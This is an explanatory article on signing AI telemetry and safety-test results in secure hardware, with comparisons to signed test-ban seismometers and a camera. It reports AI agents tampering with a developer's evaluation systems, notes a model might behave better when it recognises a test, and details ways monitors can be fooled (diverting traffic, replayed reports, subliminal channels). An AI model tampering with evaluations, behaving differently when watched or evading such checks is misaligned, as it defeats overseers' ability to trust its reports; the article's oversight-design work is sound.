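# Telemetry attestation for AI systems: signing runtime metrics at the source

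## How a reported number is signed and checked

Telemetry is data that a running system reports about itself, at intervals or when some event occurs. For an AI system, it can include the number of requests served, the load on the chips, or the outputs that a filter marked as unsafe. Telemetry attestation means signing this data where it arises, so that someone who distrusts the system's operator can check its origin. A risk indicator is a number or verdict that someone computes from telemetry to decide whether to act, such as the share of outputs flagged as unsafe or how far a model has drifted from the version its developer tested. The supervisor acts on the indicator, and can be a regulator, an auditor, a customer, or an automatic control that slows or stops the system.

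Without attestation, the operator collects the data, computes the indicator and sends it, and the supervisor has to trust the operator. Attestation adds a signed statement of which code runs on which hardware, and the supervisor can check this statement remotely. The components that read, compute, sign and send the indicator together make up the reporter, and systems differ widely in how much of the reporter the signed statement covers. Signing measurements at the source is older than modern AI. Seismic stations that monitor for nuclear tests sign their readings because the host country may have reasons to change them.

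Tampering can come from AI agents as well as operators. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its own AI agents had tampered with company systems on July 19, targeting the automated systems it uses to evaluate models. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), the tampering did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

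A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs by one character gives a quite different one. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Two programs can therefore be checked for equality by comparing their hashes.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message. If the check succeeds, somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check fails if "0.4%" is changed to "0.3%" after signing, but it still succeeds if the figure was already wrong when it was signed.

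Signatures are secure only if nobody can solve the underlying mathematical problems fast enough to forge them. In December 2026 US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The affected systems remain undisclosed, so the warning does not show that anyone can forge attestation signatures. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies joined, supports a faster move to the algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardised to withstand quantum computers. Attestation may be slow to switch because some of its keys are stored in chips that customers have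 already installed.

An operator who holds the private key can sign an invented number as easily as a true one. Attestation therefore keeps the key out of the operator's reach and ties its use to a known program. That program usually runs in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) compares several designs. Intel's SGX, on the market since 2015, sets aside encrypted memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can read. AMD's SEV isolates a whole virtual machine instead. In both, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and keeps the result. This hash, called the code measurement, identifies the program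 but does not cover the metrics it may later report.

AI complicates the arrangement because the work does not stay on the main processor. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, points out that machine-learning workloads pass data to accelerators, so the protection has to cover that path too. Newer accelerators support an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine, so the host's operating system can't read the data in transit.

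A component that measures others must itself be measured or trusted. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) description of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a computer starting up. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel could then measure an application. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so a verifier can only accept it on the manufacturer's assurance. The root of trust is the hardware, key and manufacturer that every later check depends on. AMD, for example, fuses a secret into each processor for this purpose, and a manufacturer can certify the public key that corresponds to such a secret.

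The last piece is the nonce, a fresh random number that the checking party sends and the signed reply must include. Since nobody could have known the number beforehand, the signature must have been made after the request.

### Who vouches for whom

The IETF document is informational, not a standard, and does not define message formats. It is useful here mainly because it gives the parties a common set of names. The attester is the device or program whose trustworthiness is in question. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself that is normally signed. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to make a decision, such as whether to let a device onto a network. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to collect and sign claims. The reference value provider supplies the values the verifier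 should expect.

Birkholz and colleagues list telemetry among the things that evidence may contain, so a risk indicator fits the scheme. The supervisor is the relying party, may also run the verifier, and need not be a person. In one of the document's use cases, a watchdog timer in protected hardware reboots a machine when fresh attestation results stop arriving.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. The attester can send it to the verifier, get a result back and show that result to the relying party, as a citizen shows a passport. Or the attester can send the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier, as an employer might order a background check. A supervisor has some reason to prefer the second route, because on the first the operator can keep a favourable result and present it later, and the supervisor then needs a way to tell how old the result is.

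The choice of reference value provider deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Suppose the operator writes the reporting program, compiles it, and tells the verifier which hash to expect. A match then proves only that the operator is running the program it chose. Trusted Computing Group notes that a software hash is meaningful when it is linked to something real, such as an audit. The article proposes either a single audit of a vendor's software that all customers can rely on, or publishing the deployed programs and entering them in a transparency log, an append-only public record in which deletions and changes can be detected. The log prevents an operator from deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it existed, although it does not guarantee that anyone has read the code.

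### From the fact to the accepted number

Six links connect a fact about an AI system to the number a supervisor acts on. The table lists them for a report on unsafe outputs, on the assumption that the signature comes with a code measurement and the key is secret.

| Link | In this report | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity itself | How many outputs really are unsafe | Nothing |
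| Sensor or counter | The classifier that flags outputs, and the tallies | The identity of its code, if it runs inside the measured program |
| Code that computes the indicator | The division and the rounding | The identity of the code |
| Signature | The key and the component that uses it | Depends on the manufacturer and on the secrecy of the key |
| Transport | The operator's network and the internet | Any change to the message, though not its suppression |
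| The supervisor's rule | "Investigate above 1%" | Nothing |

A signature without a code measurement protects a message only from the moment it is signed. Adding the measurement also establishes which code inside the enclave produced the message. The measurement doesn't cover anything outside the enclave or show whether the code works well. For example, if a classifier catches only half of the unsafe outputs and raises no false alarms, a correctly signed report that 0.4% of outputs are unsafe corresponds to a real share of 0.8%.

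The supervisor's rule is applied after the cryptographic checks and can make them useless. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files attestations where nobody looks, and says it must grant or withhold something based on the result. An indicator has the same weakness if it has no threshold or if crossing the threshold triggers nothing.

### A worked example

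A server handles 50,000 requests in one minute. A classifier inside the measured program flags 200 of them as unsafe, and the program reports a flag rate of 0.4% (200 ÷ 50,000). The exchange below uses invented values and follows the pattern that Ménétrey and colleagues describe for Intel's SGX.

Before the minute begins, the verifier draws a nonce and sends it to the server. Ordinary software on the server, which nobody needs to trust, passes the nonce into the enclave. The program sets its counters to zero, counts for a minute, and writes a manifest, which is the list of its claims. It then requests a report from the processor. The processor fills in the code measurement that it recorded when the program loaded, and the program attaches the hash of its manifest. A special enclave supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with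 a key to which it has exclusive access. The signed report is called a quote. Manifest and quote go back to the verifier together:

```
MANIFEST (from the measured program)
  indicator           share of requests flagged as unsafe
  period              14:05:00 to 14:06:00
  requests counted    50,000
  requests flagged    200
  value               0.4%
  nonce               5d80 c61f ... 03aa

QUOTE (from the processor and the quoting enclave)
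  code measurement    9f2c 07be ... b71e
  manifest hash       e41a 93d2 ... 6c08
  signature           over the two lines above
```

The percentage itself does not appear in the quote. The signature covers it through the manifest hash, because any change to the manifest would give a different hash. The verifier now works through these checks:

1. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key and has not revoked it.
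2. The signature fits the quote.
3. The code measurement is on the list of reference values.
4. The hash of the manifest equals the hash in the quote.
5. The nonce is the one the verifier sent, and no earlier reply has used it.
6. The figures agree with each other: 200 divided by 50,000 is 0.4%.

If everything passes, the supervisor applies the rule. With a threshold of 1%, nothing happens.

Without the code measurement, the scheme loses most of its value against a dishonest operator. If the classifier flags 2,500 requests, or 5%, the operator could load an edited program that writes 200 into the manifest whatever the classifier finds. The chip would still be genuine, the signature valid, the nonce correct and the arithmetic consistent, so a verifier would accept the false count. The measurement exposes the edit because the edited program has a different hash. The processor writes that hash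 into the report, so the program can't substitute the original's hash.

Without a nonce, the operator can keep a message from a minute when nothing went wrong and send it again when something does. The period in the manifest prevents this only if the clock behind it can be trusted. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from an outside source they cannot trust. An operator who controls the clock could set it forward, feed the program harmless traffic, and store signed reports for minutes that have not happened yet.

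A nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the signed values may be much older, and Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure that they are still fresh. The program in the example therefore resets its counters when the nonce arrives, so the counting must have begun after the verifier sent the nonce and ended before the reply came back. If the verifier had sent the nonce at the end of the minute, it would have had to rely entirely on the program's own record of when the minute was. Where many machines report to many verifiers, a central distributor can instead send out a shared identifier at intervals, and every report includes the latest one. Verifiers then don't have to track a separate nonce for every machine, but they can't tell as precisely how recent a report is.

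### Completeness

Suppose the server still handles 50,000 requests a minute, but only 10,000 of them pass through the measured program. The operator's routing software sends the other 40,000 to a second copy of the model, with no classifier attached. The program flags 40 of its 10,000 requests and reports a rate of 0.4%. All six checks pass, as they should, because the code is the audited code, the chip is genuine, the reply is fresh, and the program correctly counted every request it received.

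The missing property is completeness, which means that the reports cover all the activity they are supposed to. Let *N* be the number of requests the server handles, *n* the number that reach the measured program, and *f* the number flagged there. The program reports *f/n*. The share of all traffic that the classifier would have flagged is between *f/N*, if none of the diverted requests was unsafe, and (*f* + *N* − *n*)/*N*, if all of them were. With the figures above, the range is 0.08% to 80.08%. If 5% of the diverted requests were unsafe, the share would be (40 + 2,000) ÷ 50,000, or 4.08%, which is about ten times the signed value and well over the threshold.

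Including the request count in the manifest, as well as the percentage, helps a supervisor spot missing requests. If the supervisor knows from an independent source that the server handled about 50,000 requests, they will notice a manifest that counts only 10,000. A percentage alone, such as 0.4%, would not reveal the gap. Matching totals still don't prove that the real requests were counted, because the operator could divert 40,000 of them and send 40,000 invented, harmless ones through the program instead. The manifest would then show 50,000 counted and 40 flagged, or 0.08%, which looks better than the true figure.

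An operator can also leave out whole machines, for example by reporting from only eight of its ten servers. Birkholz and colleagues discuss devices made of several parts, such as a router with many slots, in which one lead attester gathers evidence from the others and adds evidence about the layout of the whole device. A data centre's supervisor would want something similar, but would still have to find out whether the layout omits any machines. Whole minutes of data may also be missing, which serial numbers and regular heartbeat messages are meant to reveal.

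One way to force traffic through the measured program is to make the model unusable anywhere else. In another of the IETF document's use cases, a manufacturer protects its intellectual property by releasing a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device whose protected environment has passed attestation. The same mechanism would help make the count complete, because if the model can be decrypted only inside the measured program, every answer it gives has to pass through the counter. This works when the operator rents the model. But a developer that runs its own model presumably has an unencrypted copy somewhere, and a regulator of advanced AI is most likely to be supervising developers.

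### False inputs, altered code and stolen keys

A signed number can be wrong because the reporter received false inputs, because somebody altered the reporting code, or because somebody stole the signing key. The supervisor could see the same false 0.4% in all three cases, but each leaves different traces and needs a different remedy.

A reporter that receives false input still works as designed. Diverting or inventing requests falsifies the input, and so would using software to remove the revealing part of a request before the classifier receives it. Signature checks don't detect this, because nothing the signature covers has changed. Birkholz and colleagues require that claims be collected in a way that prevents the part under examination from giving false information to the part that examines it. This is an engineering requirement that cryptography alone does not meet. Their example is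 the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. A TPM does not actively gather information but receives values from another component, so the verifier needs reason to trust the chip and that component together. A supervisor who hears that a TPM signs the telemetry should ask which component supplies its values.

Attestation handles altered reporting code better than it handles other failures, but within limits. If the operator swaps the program before it loads, the code measurement changes and the verifier rejects the report. In SGX, however, the quote contains the measurement of the program as loaded. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running program may change its behaviour without changing that measurement, and the next quote will still look valid. The verifier's list of reference values is another weak point, because someone who can add a hash to it can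 get altered code accepted without defeating the chip. The usual remedy for a buggy reporter is to fix the program, publish the new hash and remove the old one from the list, so that machines still running the faulty version fail the check.

A stolen key is worse, because the thief needs neither the program nor the enclave. The thief can write any manifest, insert the approved code measurement, copy in the nonce the verifier has just sent, and sign the result on an ordinary laptop. Every check passes until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. Birkholz and colleagues raise the same concern about the factory. If the manufacturer generates the key outside the device and copies it in, it must also protect the equipment that makes the key and the path the key travels. Part of that problem goes away if the device generates its own key and the secret half never leaves it, but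 the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from the device and not from an attacker.

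## Signed sensors: nuclear test-ban stations and a camera

A seismic station that monitors a nuclear test ban is on the territory of the state being monitored. That state controls the ground around the station and often the cable leading out of it, and if it tests a weapon, it will want the recording to show no sign of it. Cryptographers were working on this problem by the 1970s.

*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes the then-current test-ban plan, under which the United States would bury seismographs in Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would no doubt do the same in America. Engineers apparently knew how to make the buried devices tamperproof. The transmissions were the weak point, because the host could replace the real signal with a recording of undisturbed ground.

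Encrypting the transmissions with a secret key would stop this, but then the host couldn't check that they contained only seismic readings and not the results of spying. Under one proposal, the United States would hand over each month's key at the end of the month so that the Soviet Union could check what the devices had sent. Adleman and Rivest report that a month's delay was apparently unsatisfactory and that more frequent handovers made managing the keys too risky. The host couldn't have the key in advance either, because a conventional cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and a host able to read the messages could also forge them.

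Public-key cryptography lets both governments read every message while ensuring that only the seismograph can produce one. The United States generates a pair of keys, seals the private key inside the device and gives the public key to the host country. Adleman and Rivest note that the idea may have come from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

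### What the host can and cannot check

Simmons called the arrangement authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with a 48-bit reading. The device adds 16 zeros to the reading and encrypts the resulting 64 bits with the private key. Anyone with the public key can decrypt the message and check for the zeros. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible transmissions decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses will succeed about once in 65,536 attempts. The host can decrypt each message before forwarding it and hold back any with unexpected contents.

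The same paper describes a way to cheat the host. Suppose the device secretly holds two private keys, and that a reading encrypted with either one decrypts correctly under the single public key. The host sees an innocent reading in both cases. The monitoring state can work out which key the device used, and so learns one extra bit per message. Simmons named this a subliminal channel, and showed that some signature schemes have room for much more than one bit. In ElGamal's scheme the signer of a message *m* draws a fresh random number *r* and sends two values, *x* and *y*, along with the message. The numbers *p* and *w* are public and *u* is the private key:

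```
x = w^r  mod p
m = u·x + r·y  mod (p − 1)
```

A dishonest designer can put a hidden message in place of *r*. A receiver who knows *u* recovers it by solving the second equation for *r*, while everyone else sees a valid signature. The hidden message can be as long as the open one, and detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. To be fully assured, the host would therefore have to know how the device chooses its random numbers as well as read every message.

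A second problem is that the monitoring state generated the key pair, so it may have kept a copy of the private key and could use it to forge a record of an explosion that never happened. A host caught testing could therefore dismiss a genuine record as a forgery, and other governments could not tell who was right. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) addresses this dispute by chaining two or more private authentication channels together, so that each participant has to trust only the part it supplied.

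In a simplified version, the United States, the Soviet Union and a neutral state each install a signing unit in the station, and a record counts only if it carries all three signatures. A forger would need all three private keys. If the United States published its key to cast doubt on an inconvenient record, the other two signatures would still protect it. According to Simmons, no data in such a system need be secret from any participant, no group short of all the parties can forge a record undetected, and an arbiter can be convinced that the data are authentic.

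Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of development. His claim depends on the assumptions that a suitable data acquisition system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by forging, changing or resending its data. The scheme does not cover a host that interferes with what the sensor measures.

Tamper-sensing enclosures deal with part of that threat. Omura (1990), in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, writes that Simmons's seismometer contains a tamperproof module that signs each block of data before it goes to both governments and perhaps to the United Nations. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes a more recent Sandia design in which door switches, motion detectors and cameras sign their data at the source and number every message. An enclosure around each device destroys the private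 key when it detects tampering.

Someone who opens the enclosure therefore gets a device that can no longer sign. But the enclosure deters tampering only if the monitor investigates when signed messages stop, and a power failure may at first look the same as an attack. The enclosure also protects only what is inside it, so a camera with a screen in front of its lens will sign pictures of the screen.

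### How test-ban stations sign their data today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is already running. The full design has 337 facilities, 170 of them seismic stations, which send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Two Sandia papers from 1996 dealt with the network's security. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members, and signing at all critical stations. With a shared key, every member able to check the data could also forge it. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* warned that the Data Centre could be a single point of failure. Public-key signatures also help with this problem, because national data centres can check the data themselves.

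Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, explain how the main seismic stations sign their readings. The stations send data continuously, in frames that last less than 10 seconds for short-period data. A typical station measures ground motion in three directions and signs each channel separately. In the newer data format, it also signs the whole frame. An analyst can therefore check one channel by itself, and the frame's signature would fail if someone assembled a false frame from channels recorded at different times. The frames have sequence numbers, and the station also reports whether its clock is synchronised, whether a calibration signal is running, and whether the equipment vault is open.

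The station keeps its private key in tamper-resistant hardware that reports attempts to interfere with it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), this hardware token also generates the key pair. A certificate authority certifies that the public key belongs to the station, and a revocation list identifies certificates that are no longer valid. The Data Centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. Commands sent to a station also need signatures, because an outsider might otherwise be able to start a calibration at a convenient moment and disturb the recording.

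The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, reports that its station software, which handles the signing, runs at more than 100 monitoring sites. Its April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, taught operators to generate key pairs and install certificates. Because operators handle the tokens, the hardware has to protect the private key from them as well as from outsiders.

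The station's signature comes without a code measurement, so a verifier can't identify the program that handled the readings before they reached the token. The network depends on locked vaults and intrusion switches to protect that part of the path. The signature algorithm, ECDSA, uses a fresh number for each signature, as ElGamal's scheme does, so it could in principle carry Simmons's subliminal channel.

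Completeness is easier to check for a seismometer than for an AI system, because AI servers do not produce readings at a fixed rate. At the required minimum of about 40 readings a second, each seismometer channel produces some 3.5 million readings a day, so the Data Centre knows how many to expect. At least 98% of the data must arrive, and 97% must arrive within five minutes of recording. The rule still allows gaps totalling 2% of a day, or almost half an hour.

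The network also uses geophysical analysis, which does not rely on cryptography, to detect false input. Analysts watch a station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Sandia National Laboratories describe this analysis as one of two factors in authentication, with signatures and physical security together forming the other. A host country that fed an invented signal to one seismometer would have to reproduce the distant earthquakes that other stations record at the same time, and hide the explosion from stations in other countries. Supervisors of AI systems would need a comparable check, such as sensors placed outside the machine.

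### The Nikon Z6III

A photograph usually comes from a single camera, with no network of other instruments to check it against. Camera makers have nevertheless begun to sign images under C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin and edits of media. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III camera, along with the Nikon Authenticity Service, which was meant to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025).

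Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, nine days after the launch. The notice did not identify the fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) linked it to a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered, which let users combine signed and unsigned photos into a single authenticated image. The camera itself produced the valid signature, so a forger did not need to steal its key or alter the file after signing.

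Later in September Nikon emailed the photographers who had registered for the service to say that it would stop issuing certificates and revoke those it had already issued. Nikon Rumors published the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates issued will be revoked*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that the credentials on existing images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. That included pictures by people who had used the camera honestly. Genuine and false images could carry equally valid signatures, so Nikon would have needed another way to tell them apart to cancel only the signatures on false images.

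Revocation also works only if verifiers check for it, and Nikon couldn't make every website consult the list of certificates it had revoked. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Horshack had shown other checking sites still accepting the falsified images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its headline.

The signature showed only that the camera had signed the file, but a viewer would have taken it to mean that the camera had captured the scene. To support that conclusion, the signing component must accept image data only from the sensor. Usage counters inside AI chips have the same problem if software can write to the value that the chip signs.

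### An exclusive path from the sensor to the signer

One possible repair is to give a single program sole access to the sensor and have the next program check the first one's identity before using the readings. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of such an arrangement on a capability machine, a type of processor on which programs can reach memory only through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Each capability specifies a range of addresses and what its holder may do there, such as read or write. A program can derive a weaker capability from one it holds, but never a stronger one.

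In the sensor case, one enclave has exclusive access to the sensor, and a second enclave processes the readings after checking the first enclave's identity. This identity is a hash of the enclave's code and details of the system it runs on. The processor grants exclusive access to a memory region only after searching all of memory for other capabilities that overlap the region. Software commonly reads a sensor through a memory address, and when it does, exclusive access to that address prevents every other program from accessing the sensor. All other software on the machine may be hostile, including the program that starts the enclaves and carries messages between them.

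Rousseau and colleagues explain their method with a simpler case, in which a client wants a number computed by an enclave, here 42, but must get it through an untrusted program. They first prove that the enclave's code attests only to the correct result. They then use a theorem about arbitrary code, which they call a universal contract, to show that the untrusted program cannot exceed the authority of the capabilities it received, and that it cannot produce a message that passes as the enclave's unless the message satisfies the property proved for that enclave. Finally, they prove that any result the client accepts after checking the enclave's identity and the message must be 42.

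The sensor case uses a sensor reading instead of a computed number. If the checks succeed, the verifier can conclude that the known processing code produced the result from values that the known sensor code read from the sensor. The Rocq proof checker has verified every definition and proof. A camera built this way would not sign image data from another source, provided its signing code accepted messages only from the sensor enclave.

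The conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The hardware and firmware work correctly. The proof concerns a simplified machine loosely based on an existing processor design, CHERI-RISC-V, so it doesn't rule out a fault in a real chip.
- The verifier knows which enclave identities to expect, and somebody has proved that the code behind them behaves as promised.
- The two enclaves run on the same machine. A distant supervisor also needs a signature made with a key built into the hardware.

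The guarantee also covers only results that the verifier accepts. In the logic that Rousseau and colleagues use, a program that runs forever or stops with an error still counts as safe if it breaks none of the stated rules. Hostile software could therefore withhold readings without contradicting the proof. A supervisor would need sequence numbers or an expected rate of readings, as the seismic network has, to notice that some were missing.

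The proof models the sensor and starts from the value that the sensor delivers, so it does not cover how that value came about. If someone points the camera at a good print of a false image, the sensor enclave will read real values from a real sensor, and the second enclave will process them correctly. The same problem arises if someone moves a seismometer from bedrock onto foam.

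## Safety tests and guardrails run inside secure hardware

An enclave can run a safety test of an AI model from input to score, because the test's inputs are files that a program can hash: the model's weights, the test questions and the code that scores the answers. To a lesser extent, the same is true of a guardrail, a filter that checks what users send to an AI system or what the system sends back. A seismometer or a camera, by contrast, takes its input from the physical world, where the operator can interfere with it.

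Researchers have built one system for safety tests and another for guardrails. The first signs a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The second signs individual responses from an AI agent to show that a guardrail ran before each response was sent.

### Signing a benchmark score

An outside audit has to keep the model's weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. A model trained on the questions would score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. It also mentions a leading developer that tried 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result.

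*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test on the model inside an enclave, on a machine that neither the auditor nor the model's owner needs to trust. The auditor shows the test only to a regulator, who approves it beforehand.

An optional preparation stage shrinks the model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave makes the smaller version, hashes both versions, and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes in a transparency log. The audit then runs as follows:

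1. A new enclave starts, creates a key pair, and publishes a signed statement of its code measurement and public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps hostile code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest of the program.
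4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, has the hardware sign the hashes, publishes the score and the signed statement in the log, and shuts down.

Every enclave creates its own keys, so the auditor has to upload the test again for each run. A developer therefore can't quietly repeat the audit until it gives a good score.

Users talk to the model through a third enclave, which downloads the earlier statements from the log. The developer uploads the model again, and the enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful reply can show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

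Schnabl and colleagues write that the statement binds the score to the model and the test, but in step 4 of their published pseudocode, the hardware signs only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the score beside them. In a system built exactly that way, anyone relaying the message could change the score without invalidating the signature. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this.

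The preparation stage creates a problem that is harder to fix, because it lets a developer audit the quantised model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. The signature shows that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. The enclave would not detect this, because the model's hash would be the same in the audit and in use.

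### What the prototype scored and cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves have no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run such models, so it had to run on ordinary processor cores with its weights reduced to 4 bits. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave and on a rented GPU.

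| Set-up | Machine, per hour | Per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU correct | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, model at 16 bits | $0.89 | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

An audit of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave causes little of the delay, since the same number of cores ran only about 10% faster without it. But it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the total at 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that ratio fits the four-core run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the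 GPU.

The first three rows use the same quantised model, yet its MMLU score varies by four percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about four points in either direction. Signing a score of 51.4% protects it from tampering but doesn't make it accurate to a tenth of a point.

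The score also depends on choices in the test code, such as whether to count the model's unreadable answers. Leaving them out would raise the enclave's MMLU score from 51.4% to 57.4%. The hash of the test code fixes which rule the auditor used, but the public can't see that rule if only the auditor and the regulator have the code.

Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. Nvidia's recent GPUs can extend the enclave's protection to the GPU itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that a single H100 chip produced 18% to 21% more tokens per second with the protection off than with it on. On the later Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on well-configured systems with up to eight GPUs,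 and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, though they compared both modes on the same machine.

### Auditing a company's private model

Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, have since used a GPU enclave to test the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran the evaluation with questions from AILuminate, a benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

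In the general design, each side reads and approves the other's code before the enclave runs it. Either side may redact proprietary code, provided a tool confirms that the redacted parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google did not manage this for Gemini because rewriting the model's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering. Some of the code therefore went uninspected, which AVERI accepted.

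Google also signed and verified the attestation report through its own services, and it owned the model and the cloud that ran it. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. That assurance is weaker for an auditor whose cloud provider is the company under audit than for a customer of a neutral cloud. Outsiders also can't rebuild every layer of the software to check its code measurement, because some builds require private signing keys.

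AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves. No code measurement covers the grading, so AVERI knows what it scored, but anyone else has to trust its judgement. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle to such audits, ahead of computing costs. Larger models will also need enclaves that span many machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

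They speculate that attestation could help contain a highly capable model during a test, because the enclave's hash would stop matching if the model altered its surroundings. It seems doubtful that the hash would reflect changes made after the code loads, since they also describe an enclave that an administrator could log in to and modify after it had issued its signed hash.

### Signing each response

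AI agents pose a different problem. Many small developers run them as online services, and a user has no way of knowing whether an advertised guardrail is switched on. The developer may have skipped it or edited it, and won't publish the agent's instructions, which are trade secrets. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose attaching a proof to the response:

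```
r = f(x, s)         response to input x from private agent s
m                   code measurement of the public program f
d = Hash(x, r)      commitment to the input and the response
σ                   attestation document: m and d, signed by the platform
```

The program *f* contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures *f* as it starts, and only then does *f* load the private agent *s*, so *m* gives nothing away about the agent. From then on *f* stands between the agent and the outside world. It passes inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail, and then asks the platform to sign *m* and *d*. A user who has *x*, *r* and *σ* can make three checks offline:

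- The signature leads back to the platform's published certificate. This establishes that a genuine enclave issued the document and that nobody has changed it since.
- The measurement *m* matches the one computed from the public source code. This establishes that *f* ran, guardrail included.
- Hashing *x* and *r* gives *d*. This establishes that the document belongs to this response and this question.

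Like the flag rate in the earlier example, the hash is useful only with the code measurement, because a program with no guardrail could also hash an unfiltered response. Users therefore need a way to work out the expected *m* from the public source code. Trask and colleagues recommend builds that always produce identical files from the same source. Anyone can then repeat the build, and a single honest person whose build has a different hash can expose a substitution.

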